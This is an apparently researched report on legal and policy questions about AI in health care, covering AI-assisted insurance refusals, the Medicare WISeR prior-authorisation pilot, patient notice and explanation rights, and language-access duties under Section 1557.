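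That order, issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the staff involved, and what its internal AI Review Board did. It does not have to disclose the source code. The documents on pay and discipline are probably more useful than the code for judging the human review.

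The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company may have changed other policies at the same time. The court ordered it to produce records from 2017 onwards partly to find out whether it did.

No court has decided whether AI replaced the promised review. The plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for plans that didn't deliver that review (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wants to rely on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which generally prevents lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved, and on 1 September the court let it amend its defence. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set 31 December 2026 as the deadline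 for requesting class status and December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. In September the court told both sides to propose extensions (*Scheduling Order*, 2026), so a trial before 2028 looks unlikely.

### What state laws mean by review

If a law only forbids refusals based solely on AI, a reviewer might comply by glancing at the software's conclusion and agreeing. Some states also require the reviewer to exercise independent judgement or read the patient's own record. The table lists the main rules, starting with the most demanding. It relies mostly on National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). The entries for Arizona and California follow Mondaq, and Colorado's follows the bill sponsors' statement in EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*.

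| State and law | Status | What has to happen before a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, SB 5395 | In force since June 2026 | A licensed clinician considers the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's individual circumstances |
| Colorado, HB26-1139 | Signed in 2026 | A qualified person reviews the case and decides on the patient's own history and circumstances, not only on group data |
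| California, SB 1120 | In force | A clinician leads an individual assessment |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | Enacted in 2025 | Clinical staff review each refusal individually, and medical directors use independent judgement without relying solely on any other source |
| Utah, SB 319 | In force from January 2027 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on any other source |
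| Georgia, SB 444 | In force from January 2027 | A clinical peer takes part in the review, and AI must not supersede that person's judgement |
| Iowa, HF 2635 | In force since July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the refusal, and AI is not its sole basis |
| Oklahoma, HB 3675 | Not enacted as of July 2026 | A qualified person reviews the AI's decision before it becomes final |

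Suppose a clinician reviewing a case reads the software's two-line summary, sees "criteria not met" and agrees after ten seconds. Oklahoma's bill would probably allow this because, as Mondaq points out, it neither requires independent judgement nor forbids reliance on the output. Iowa's law might allow it too, since the insurer could say that the clinician's agreement was a second basis for the refusal. In Washington, the clinician would have broken the law by not considering the patient's history.

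This example is harder to assess under the Arizona and Utah laws, which require independent judgement. The reviewer has hardly exercised any, but an insurer could claim otherwise, and a regulator can't inspect what somebody was thinking. Software usually logs whether the reviewer opened the record and for how long, so a duty to read particular documents is easier to enforce than a duty to think independently. However, a reviewer can open a record and still defer to the AI.

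Washington also lets its insurance commissioner audit the AI and requires periodic review of its accuracy. Alabama, which enacted a similar law in April 2026, makes insurers certify that they review their tools periodically. These checks concern the software, so a regulator that wants to find out what the human reviewer contributes could also ask insurers to run planted-error tests.

The states differ just as much on what insurers must disclose. Indiana, whose law dates from March 2026, requires insurers to disclose when they use AI to refuse a prior authorisation request or to downcode a claim (pay it at a lower rate). Alabama insurers must tell policyholders that they use AI in reviews, and Utah insurers will have to say so on their websites and inform the state. In Washington, patients who are refused coverage receive the credentials and specialty of the clinician responsible, and the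 commissioner receives the percentage of refusals made with the help of AI. Iowa requires insurers to give written reasons and explain how to appeal, but not to disclose their use of AI. Georgia's law doesn't explicitly require insurers to tell members about AI, and Oklahoma's bill wouldn't either.

Other bills died in New Hampshire and Louisiana in 2026, and National Law Review reported in July that one in Pennsylvania had been on hold since May.

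### Medicare's own experiment

The federal government is now testing AI-assisted refusals in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorisation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, announced a six-year pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). Since January 2026, technology companies have reviewed requests for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

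The services include skin substitutes, which cover wounds, and steroid injections into the spine. CMS had good reason to look at some of them. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF's finding that average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. The pilot excludes emergencies and services where delay could put patients at substantial risk.

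Doctors can request approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. If the company refuses a request, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

The companies earn a share of the savings from their refusals. HFMA quotes the American Hospital Association, which puts the share at 10% to 20% and calls it a "perverse incentive" to refuse appropriate care. In response, CMS cites several safeguards: a company gets no payment for a refusal that is later overturned, it bears the cost of processing resubmissions, and CMS audits its decisions and pays it less if they are inaccurate or slow.

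The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records on the pilot. The records show that low quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. If a treatment costs Medicare $5,000 and the company's share is 15%, the company earns about $750 for refusing it, or $675 with the largest reduction, and no such payment for approving it. Losing the whole $750 when a refusal is overturned is a much stronger deterrent, but it only works if the doctor or patient pursues the case.

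#### Approvals and delays

Approval rates have varied widely. Officials and the company in Texas estimated early on that 62% of requests were approved on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. In Washington, one company had approved 47% of the requests it decided by 30 March, according to an advocacy group's study reported by HEALTH CARE un-covered. Ohio's company, Innovaccer, reported an approval rate of about 80% after dismissing 22% of logged cases for reasons such as an ineligible provider, according to Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026).

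EFF contrasts the Texas figure with about 92% in Medicare Advantage, according to Mondaq. The comparison is a little unfair because CMS chose these services for their risk of waste, and some refused requests succeed after the doctor resubmits them. But the gap between Washington and Ohio is hard to explain without better data. It may reflect different patients and paperwork, or the companies may decide the same request differently. Before the launch, Innovaccer had told CMS that it would approve everything automatically until its software was ready.

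CMS could answer much of this question by publishing comparable figures. In a letter dated 22 June, Rep. DelBene and other members of Congress noted that CMS had released no comprehensive data (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). They asked for approval rates by state, the share of refusals overturned after a discussion between clinicians, and whether the company's clinician worked in a relevant specialty.

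Accounts of delay also differ. CMS told the members that decisions took between less than a day and about three days. They replied that this seemed to leave out the wait for a tracking number, which the doctor needs before claiming payment. The records EFF obtained show that many requests missed the 72-hour standard and one was pending for 83 days. CMS asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or corrective plans within three months, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

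Some individual refusals raise doubts about the clinicians' review. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told CBS News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, and that the company still refused spinal surgery because of numbness. Another doctor's patient needed an injection in the neck, but the refusal discussed the mid-back. The doctors suspect AI errors, while Humata's chief executive says he hasn't heard of any. If these accounts are accurate, a clinician who compared the refusal with the record should have caught the mistake, whether software or a person made it. A few accounts can't establish how often this happens.

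#### Was the refused care needed?

Use of the covered services has fallen. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot's launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that use of spinal steroid injections was 15.0% lower than expected without the pilot, and use of the other services was 19.5% lower. The researchers can't yet tell whether patients missed wasteful care or care they needed. The fall also includes treatments that doctors no longer request because of the paperwork, so reviewers never see those cases.

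In May, the Government Accountability Office found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before launching it. In the summer, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end it. CMS plans to add more services. According to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026), CMS is also introducing "gold cards", which exempt providers from review if they make at least ten requests and at least 90% are approved. This rewards careful doctors and saves reviewers' time. But in a state with a low approval rate, doctors won't qualify if reviewers wrongly reject too many of their requests.

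### Appeals

An appeal is the main complaint route for a patient whose insurer refuses to pay. In 2025, large insurers refused on average 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 18% in Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, according to Healthcare Dive.

Few patients challenge these refusals. California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High* reports that patients or their doctors appealed about one in ten Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 900 were never appealed, and about 81 of the 100 appeals succeeded at least partly. If a quarter of those 900 refusals were wrong, 225 patients would have gone without cover they were due, nearly three times as many as the appeals helped.

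Nobody knows what share of refusals are wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the success rate of appeals can't simply be applied to refusals that weren't appealed. The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is based on this mistake. It comes from a lawsuit that alleges about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer judged badly. At Duly Health and Care, about 60% of the refusals overturned on appeal resulted from administrative problems such as missing records. An attentive reviewer might have phoned for the missing records, but these errors were not medical. Appeals succeed much less often in other types of insurance. Vollers (2025) cites a KFF analysis in which patients appealed fewer than 1% of refusals and lost more than half of those appeals.

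The figures are worse for skilled-nursing care, the kind at issue in the UnitedHealth case. Federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed refusals ended in approval, and 97% where naviHealth had processed the request. For the people who appealed, the original review mostly caused delay. The small gap between the two figures suggests that the problem extends well beyond one company's algorithm.

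If an insurer upholds its refusal to cover care, someone outside the company can review the case. The Affordable Care Act requires most private health plans to offer external review by an independent organisation, whose decision binds the insurer. A Medicare Advantage plan must send a refusal it upholds to an outside reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask.

External review removes the financial motive, which a rule about the insurer's own clinicians can't do. But the outside reviewer still works from a file, and if the file gives the software's conclusion first, that conclusion may influence the second decision too. External review also can't help people who never make the first appeal. A regulator could have independent clinicians reread a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, and order insurers to reopen the wrong ones. A sample of a few hundred would also give the first reasonable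 estimate of how often an insurer's reviewers wrongly refuse care.

### When patients use AI as well

Patients have begun to use AI to write appeals. Amy Smith's insurer refused several times to cover a liver transplant for her rare bile duct cancer. She won approval with help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to draft appeal letters, and received the liver in May 2026. In North Carolina, the non-profit Counterforce Health offers a free tool that reads the refusal letter, searches the patient's policy and medical research, and drafts a reply.

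AI tools that write appeal letters could matter most to people who give up because the process is too difficult. They could also discourage doubtful refusals, since insurers gain less from these when they expect a competent appeal. No trial has yet shown that patients with AI-written letters win more often, and a company's successes don't show how many of its customers lost.

An appeal letter drafted by AI can also be well written but wrong. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School warns that patients may not notice when AI misstates medical information and damages their appeal. Patients have to check the AI's output, as the insurer's reviewer does, but with much less training. Mathew Evins's insurer refused to cover his back surgery 48 hours beforehand, and his appeal with a letter drafted by a chatbot failed. He then went to Sheer Health, a company that combines AI with human staff. It found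 a coding error in his records, and he got approval about three weeks later.

If appeals become easier to write, insurers will receive more of them and may automate their replies. UnitedHealth subsidiaries have filed patents for technology that could generate requests, decide them, appeal refusals and review those appeals, although a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the technology. Iowa's law would limit such automation by requiring qualified reviewers or clinical peers to take part in appeals. Louisiana's failed bill would have gone further by barring insurers from using AI in any later review when a patient appealed because AI had been used.

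## What must patients be told about AI in their care?

Patients can't challenge an AI system's part in their care unless they know it was used. The man whose hoarseness turned out to be cancer complained only about the wait, because nobody had told him that software had ranked his referral. The hospital might have owed him notice that it used AI, an explanation of the AI's part in the decision, or enough detail to contest the decision.

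"We use AI to sort referrals" gives a patient notice that AI is used, while an explanation tells the patient how their own referral was handled: "The software ranked you as non-urgent, and a nurse approved the rank without seeing your letter." To contest the rank in time, the patient would also have needed to know that the software handles unusual wording badly, and whom to ask for another look.

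### Laws that require notice

In most cases, US informed consent law may not require doctors to disclose that they use AI, according to the law professor Sara Gerke in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). Some states have therefore passed specific laws.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a person, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers' AI-Generated Patient Communications* says the law excludes administrative messages, such as those about scheduling and billing. The hoarse man's appointment letter would therefore need no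 disclaimer. AB 3030 also doesn't require providers to tell patients about software that ranks them, because it covers only messages that AI writes to patients.

The California Legislature's *California AB 3030* (2024) also exempts any message that a licensed or certified health professional has "read and reviewed". There is a reasonable case for this, because a doctor who checks and sends a draft takes responsibility for it, as with a letter drafted by a secretary. But the law sets no minimum standard for the review, and reviewers often miss errors in AI output. LexBlog reports concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

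A clinic may also be unable to prove that anyone read the message. The University of California, San Francisco, has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read an AI-drafted consultation note before signing it, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine there, doubts that anyone would be fully attentive to the fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones.

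Texas's newer law, HB 149, has no such exemption. Since January 2026, providers have had to disclose their use of AI by the day they first provide a service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) requires the notice to be conspicuous and in plain language, but allows it to be a hyperlink to a web page. An older Texas law, SB 1188, also requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

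The scope of HB 149 is unclear. The health care provision applies when a provider uses AI "in relation to" a service, but the required disclosure is that the person "is interacting with" an AI system. Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the law as covering care in which the patient interacts with AI. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* says it could affect virtually any AI system used in care. The hoarse man never interacted with the triage software, so he would get notice only under the broader reading.

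Patients in Texas can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under HB 149. A provider that breaks the law has 60 days to correct the violation before the attorney general can bring a case.

Italy's 2025 AI law gives patients a right to know that AI is in use but doesn't specify when or in what detail they must be told. It also creates no duties for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act (Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025), so it is doubtful how much a patient could demand. France's rule is more specific and requires health professionals who use a machine-learning medical device for prevention, diagnosis or treatment to ensure that the patient knows about it and, where appropriate, about the resulting interpretation (French Business Law's *Article L4001-3 of the French Public Health Code*). In the United Kingdom,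 the National Commission has proposed a right to know when AI is involved.

### How patients react to notice

Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites a survey in which 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be told if AI was used in their care.

Telling patients that AI wrote a message seems to reduce their satisfaction only slightly. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) showed fictional exchanges with a clinic to 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee. They varied both who wrote each reply and who was named as its author. Participants slightly preferred the replies that AI had written. Regardless of who wrote the reply, 78% were satisfied when the label named AI, compared with 82% when it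 named a human and 81% when there was no label.

The researchers then asked people which of five disclosures they preferred. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That sentence is misleading if software wrote the reply and Dr. T. only skimmed it. A clinic that chooses the most popular wording may therefore reassure patients without telling them how much the software did.

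Telling patients about AI may have a larger effect on what they are willing to say. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* cited a University of Edinburgh study as finding that patients could be less likely to disclose sensitive information, such as substance abuse, if they knew that AI was processing the consultation. The study is a review of 27 articles about AI note-writing tools, only 13 of them empirical. It acknowledges, according to Medical Economics, that its analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. STV News' *AI scribes failing to capture 'vital information' when generating medical notes* quotes the review as saying that a lack of trust "may lead to less disclosure". The review doesn't measure this effect, but it gives good reason to investigate it.

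*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 103 patients in New York who had experience of note-writing tools. With such a tool running, 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illegal activity. For a routine physical examination, 63% expected no change in their behaviour. The answers are partly hypothetical, and the patients were mostly young and well educated, so the figures are only a rough guide to what people would withhold.

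In a related experiment, Moritz Reis and colleagues randomly assigned 500 people to describe symptoms of common conditions to either an AI chatbot or a physician. Those who thought they were writing to AI gave descriptions that were less useful for judging urgency. The symptoms were simulated, and real patients may describe theirs more carefully. Gunnar Bartsch of the University of Würzburg reports that the researchers suggest chatbots should show examples of good descriptions and ask for missing details.

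Clinics should still tell patients about AI. A patient who withholds information because a company will receive the recording is protecting something that matters to them. If the clinic hides the recording, it gets a fuller history by deceiving the patient. It would be better to offer to switch the tool off for part of the visit, which only works if the clinician can still take notes by hand.

The amount of detail also affects whether patients consent. In the New York study, 84 of the 103 patients consented after a brief description of the tool, but only 57 did when the description also covered its AI features, data storage and the companies involved. Patients who agree after a one-line notice may therefore be agreeing to less than the clinic assumes.

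### Who gets an explanation under Article 86?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. Under the text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Several conditions apply:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
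- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the same right.

Annex III includes emergency triage and eligibility for public health services, but not diagnosis.

Ana and Ben are invented patients. Ana goes to an emergency department with chest pain. Triage software gives her low priority, a nurse accepts that ranking, and she waits five hours with an undetected heart attack. Ben has a chest scan. Software flags nothing suspicious, a radiologist agrees, and ten months later another hospital finds a lung cancer that was already visible on the first scan.

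Ana can ask the hospital what part the software played. The hospital might have to tell her that the software ranked her by her age, pulse and answers to six questions, and that the nurse relied on the rank. The nurse's involvement doesn't defeat her claim, because Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. But the duties for listed uses start only in December 2027, and a hospital might argue until then that its software doesn't yet count as high-risk.

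Ben has no right to an explanation under Article 86. His software is probably high-risk too, but only because it is a medical device, and Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason. This exclusion might be justified because national law already requires doctors to explain diagnoses. But those duties don't necessarily include explaining what the software contributed, and Ben may have been harmed as badly as Ana.

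The text of Article 86 is narrower than the reading in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026), which treats the Act as a basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations in general, including those from medical devices. The hoarse man, whose referral wasn't an emergency, would probably be in Ben's position.

### How far the 2025 court ruling fills the gap

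In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a woman was refused a phone contract after an algorithm judged her financially unreliable. The company would not explain the result, partly to protect its trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of such decisions. According to BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a consumer organisation, the company had to explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it had actually used.

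The court did not think a complicated formula would be enough. It suggested that an explanation might show how far different personal data would have changed the result. For Ana, this could mean learning that the software would have given her high priority if she had been a man. The court also held that a company can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets. The company has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

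Like the GDPR's other rules on automated decisions, this right generally does not apply when a person is meaningfully involved. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since the human oversight meant to protect patients can also weaken their claim to an explanation. Ben could rely on the ruling only if the radiologist's part in the decision was too small to count as meaningful, and he would struggle to show that without the hospital's logs.

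| Rule | Ana, emergency triage | Ben, chest scan |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision | No right |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Explanation if human involvement was not meaningful | The same, but hard to prove |
| French notice rule, if treated in France | Notice if the software is a machine-learning medical device used in her care | Notice and, where appropriate, the resulting interpretation |

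Ben also has a general right under the GDPR to a copy of his personal data, which should include the software's output on his scan if the hospital kept it. The output would show him what the software found, but not how the radiologist used it.

BEUC wants official guidelines to make hospitals and other deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and give reasons if they refuse. This would help people like Ana, who may not know they can ask. Guidelines can't extend Article 86 to Ben, because lawmakers would have to change its text.

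### What a patient needs to contest a diagnosis

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm set out what patients need in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020). They argue that the explanation of an AI diagnosis should allow the patient to contest it effectively, which takes four kinds of information:

- Data: what information about the patient the system used.
- Bias: which groups of patients the system may serve less well.
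- Performance: how accurate the system is.
- Division of labour: what the system did and what health professionals did.

Ploug and Holm point out that this is a weaker demand than explaining how the model works internally. It therefore avoids the problem Ankolekar raises, which is that demands for transparency can push developers towards simpler and less accurate models.

It would also be more useful to Ben than a heat map of his scan. Suppose the hospital tells him that the software used only the image and not his 30-year smoking history, that it misses three in ten growths smaller than 6 millimetres, and that the radiologist saw its result before looking at the scan. Ben would then have specific grounds for asking another radiologist to review the scan.

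A busy service couldn't explain all this to everyone. A radiology department that reads 20,000 chest scans a year would need about 1,670 hours to spend five minutes on an explanation for each one, roughly the working year of one full-time radiologist. But the facts about bias and performance are the same for every patient until the manufacturer updates the tool, so the department could put them in an information sheet. If the sheet takes 20 hours to prepare, and staff spend 45 minutes with each of the 200 patients (1%) who ask about their own scan, the total is 170 hours, about a tenth as much.

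Much of this information ought to exist already. After a complaint under HB 149, the Texas attorney general can demand a description of the data a system uses, the measures of its performance, its known limitations and the arrangements for monitoring it. A provider that can meet this demand could give patients most of the same information.

Bias and the division of labour between AI and staff are harder to disclose. Many hospitals haven't tested all their models for bias, and a manufacturer's figures may not apply to local patients. A log may show that a radiologist approved a result but not whether they examined the scan first. The hospital should then tell the patient that it doesn't know whether they did.

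Information about AI is also of little use to patients unless someone will reconsider the diagnosis. Ploug and Holm have since argued for a right to a second opinion on AI diagnoses. A radiologist giving a second opinion on a scan should read it without seeing the software's output. If each reading took 15 minutes, 200 a year would add 50 hours of work.

Even a well-run process would mainly help patients who already suspect a mistake, such as those who disagree with a diagnosis or a low priority. Ben was told that his scan was clear, so he had no reason to question it for ten months. Only routine checks by the hospital could have found his cancer sooner.

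### When notice becomes noise

Law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues think telling patients about every AI tool is impractical and can be bad for them, because it may overwhelm them and erode trust (Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*). They note that doctors don't usually mention the software that automatically reads heart tracings, although it also affects treatment. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* adds that patients rarely read or understand the forms they already receive, and often have to accept them or go without care at that clinic.

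On the broad reading of HB 149, a Texas hospital could probably comply by linking to a list of 60 AI tools in its admission papers, without telling patients which tool affected them. Cavalier and colleagues cite ethicists who argue that respect for patients requires full disclosure, regardless of its effect on patient satisfaction. But if nobody reads the list, it does little for patients' autonomy.

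The usual alternative is to tell patients more when a tool has a greater effect. Gerke favours "proportionate transparency", and a proposal that Kusterbeck reported in 2024 would involve patients more as the risk rises. This approach is better, provided that the hospital doesn't define "effect" too narrowly. A hospital might consider note-writing tools low-risk because they don't choose treatments, but 59% of the New York patients didn't want the tool's supplier to have their data. It might also class referral ranking as administration, although a low rank can delay a cancer diagnosis by months.

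A hospital could publish a register of all its AI tools and record in each patient's file which ones it used. Staff would then tell patients individually about a tool when it could substantially change their care or when they have a real choice about it. For software that reads heart tracings, the register would usually be enough, but staff would need to ask the patient before a note-writing tool starts recording.

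For the hoarse man, the notice could be three sentences in his appointment letter, in a language he reads: "Software helped us decide how soon to see you. It can make mistakes. If you are getting worse or think you should be seen sooner, call this number and a nurse will read your GP's letter."

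## How can communication that fits a patient's language and culture be required?

Texas requires providers to disclose their use of AI in plain language, but a notice in plain English doesn't help a patient who reads only Vietnamese. A law that required "culturally appropriate" communication without defining it would be hard to enforce, because a hospital and an inspector could disagree in good faith about whether a letter complied. The term covers at least five separate things, and an inspector can check each in records or by asking patients. The last column of the table compares them with the main US rule on the subject, made under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act.

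| Element | What an inspector could check | US rule under Section 1557 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The patient got the text, or an interpreter, in the language on their file | Yes, through "reasonable steps" |
| Reading level | Patients can explain what they have to do next | No standard |
| Disability format | The patient got the large print, braille, captions or other aid they needed | Yes |
| Family and community | The file names the people the patient wants involved, and staff included them | Covers communication with companions, but not their part in decisions |
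| A group's understanding of health and data | A body the group chose has agreed to the way a system uses its data | No duty |

Readability formulas are a weak test of reading level because they mostly measure word and sentence length. Asking patients to explain instructions in their own words, a method called teach-back, works in any language and shows whether they understood.

Staff also need to ask about speaking and reading separately. Someone who speaks English well enough for a consultation may be unable to read a consent form. The US health department's *OGA Language Access Plan* (2024), written for its Office of Global Affairs, notes that deaf people may not use American Sign Language and may have limited written English. Deaf people with limited written English may be unable to follow English captions.

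### Is the US rule still in force?

Section 1557 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current rule in 2024. The rule covers "virtually all entities operating in the health care system", according to the National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group.

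In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi voided parts of the rule, but only to the extent that they treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The notice in Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force, and in June 2026 HHS committed to keep enforcing the protections on race, national origin, age and disability.

A July 2026 change in how HHS enforces Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 matters more for AI. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS used to enforce it against practices with a "disparate impact", meaning that they harmed one group more than others, even if nobody intended it. HHS now enforces it only against intentional discrimination, though it will still consider statistical differences as evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact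 Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that HHS made the change without first inviting public comment and that it took effect immediately.

The Section 1557 rule's specific prohibitions on race and national origin discrimination come from the Title VI regulations, so the July change probably narrows them too. But the duties on language and AI tools are in the Section 1557 rule's own text, and LeadingAge describes the July changes as limited to Title VI. A hospital that fails to take reasonable steps to provide an interpreter therefore still breaks the rule, even if it didn't intend to discriminate.

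An AI tool that works worse for one group is now much harder to challenge. In the hypothetical hospital where triage software made more errors for patients who needed an interpreter, nobody intended the difference. A regulator could once have challenged the difference because of its effect, but would now probably need evidence of intent, such as a decision to keep the software unchanged after seeing the error rates.

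HHS argues that the old provisions went beyond the statute and pushed organisations to make decisions based on race to avoid enforcement. In *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, about a similar change at the Department of Justice, the National Health Law Program argues that effects-based rules helped communities challenge barriers that look neutral, including those facing people with limited English. For AI, the advocates have the better argument on the facts, because few developers intend a model to fail a particular group. Whether the statute allows effects-based rules is a separate legal question.

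### Translation and interpreters

The language provisions, as set out in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, allow hospitals to use machine translation. A qualified human translator has to review the result if any of these conditions applies:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

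Discharge instructions nearly always meet at least one condition. A reminder to stop a blood thinner five days before an appointment also meets at least one, but a reminder that gives only the appointment's time and place may not.

A qualified translator has demonstrated proficiency in both languages, translates without adding or omitting anything, and follows professional ethics. A bilingual nurse saying they are fluent isn't enough, according to *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a guidance letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights. The rule doesn't specify how long a translator's review should take or how many errors the translator may miss. A translator who checks 40 fluent pages in a row may overlook one wrong dose, just as a radiologist may overlook a rare cancer.

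A hospital has to offer a qualified interpreter for conversations, free of charge. The definition of "qualified" refers to proficiency, impartiality and interpreters' ethics, so the interpreter is most naturally read as a person. A speech-translation app can help while the interpreter is on the way, but a hospital that offers only the app probably doesn't comply.

The rule also treats interpreting as separate from a relative's role in decisions. A patient may want her son in the room for every decision, but if he interprets, he might soften a bad prognosis or leave out a question about alcohol. Hospitals can't require patients to bring an interpreter. An adult companion may interpret only in an emergency, or if the patient asks for this in private with a qualified interpreter present and the arrangement is appropriate. A child may interpret only in an emergency, until a qualified interpreter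 arrives.

Patients with disabilities are entitled to communication as effective as everyone else's, with free aids where they need them. Websites and apps must meet the WCAG 2.1 AA technical standard, as must products that a contractor supplies, such as a chatbot on a hospital's website. Mondaq's *Health And Human Services Follows Department Of Justice's Lead* (2026) reports that HHS postponed the deadline for meeting this standard by a year, to May 2027 for organisations with at least 15 employees and May 2028 for smaller ones.

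### Decision tools and grievances

The Section 1557 rule also bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both paper flowcharts and AI models. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

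The HHS Office for Civil Rights' letter *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes an equation for kidney function that produced different results depending on whether the clinician selected "Black" or "non-Black". It led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. A hospital can switch to a newer equation that doesn't adjust for race. The letter also suggests auditing tools in real use, having staff who can override and report a tool's decisions, and telling patients about risky tools. None of these measures is compulsory, and the office expects more from a large hospital than from a small practice.

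The duty to look for risky tools has a large gap. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that the rule doesn't directly address implicit bias, which accounts for much of the bias in health AI. For example, the US algorithm that measured need by past spending disadvantaged Black patients without using race as an input. The guidance seems to stretch the rule's wording to cover some of these cases, such as pulse oximeters, which can overestimate the oxygen levels of patients with darker skin even though race isn't an input. But guidance isn't binding, and the office's current leadership may read the rule more narrowly.

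Organisations with at least 15 employees must also appoint a coordinator and have a written procedure for the "prompt and equitable" resolution of discrimination grievances. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) requires them to keep grievance records for at least three years after resolving a grievance, but sets no deadline for resolving it. If the civil rights office finds discrimination, it can order a remedy, including for former patients, and can begin to withdraw federal funding.

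In a US hospital, the hoarse man could use this procedure only if he alleged that his low rank was related to a protected characteristic, such as his age or national origin. A complaint that the software ranks everyone badly wouldn't qualify.

### What AI translation gets wrong

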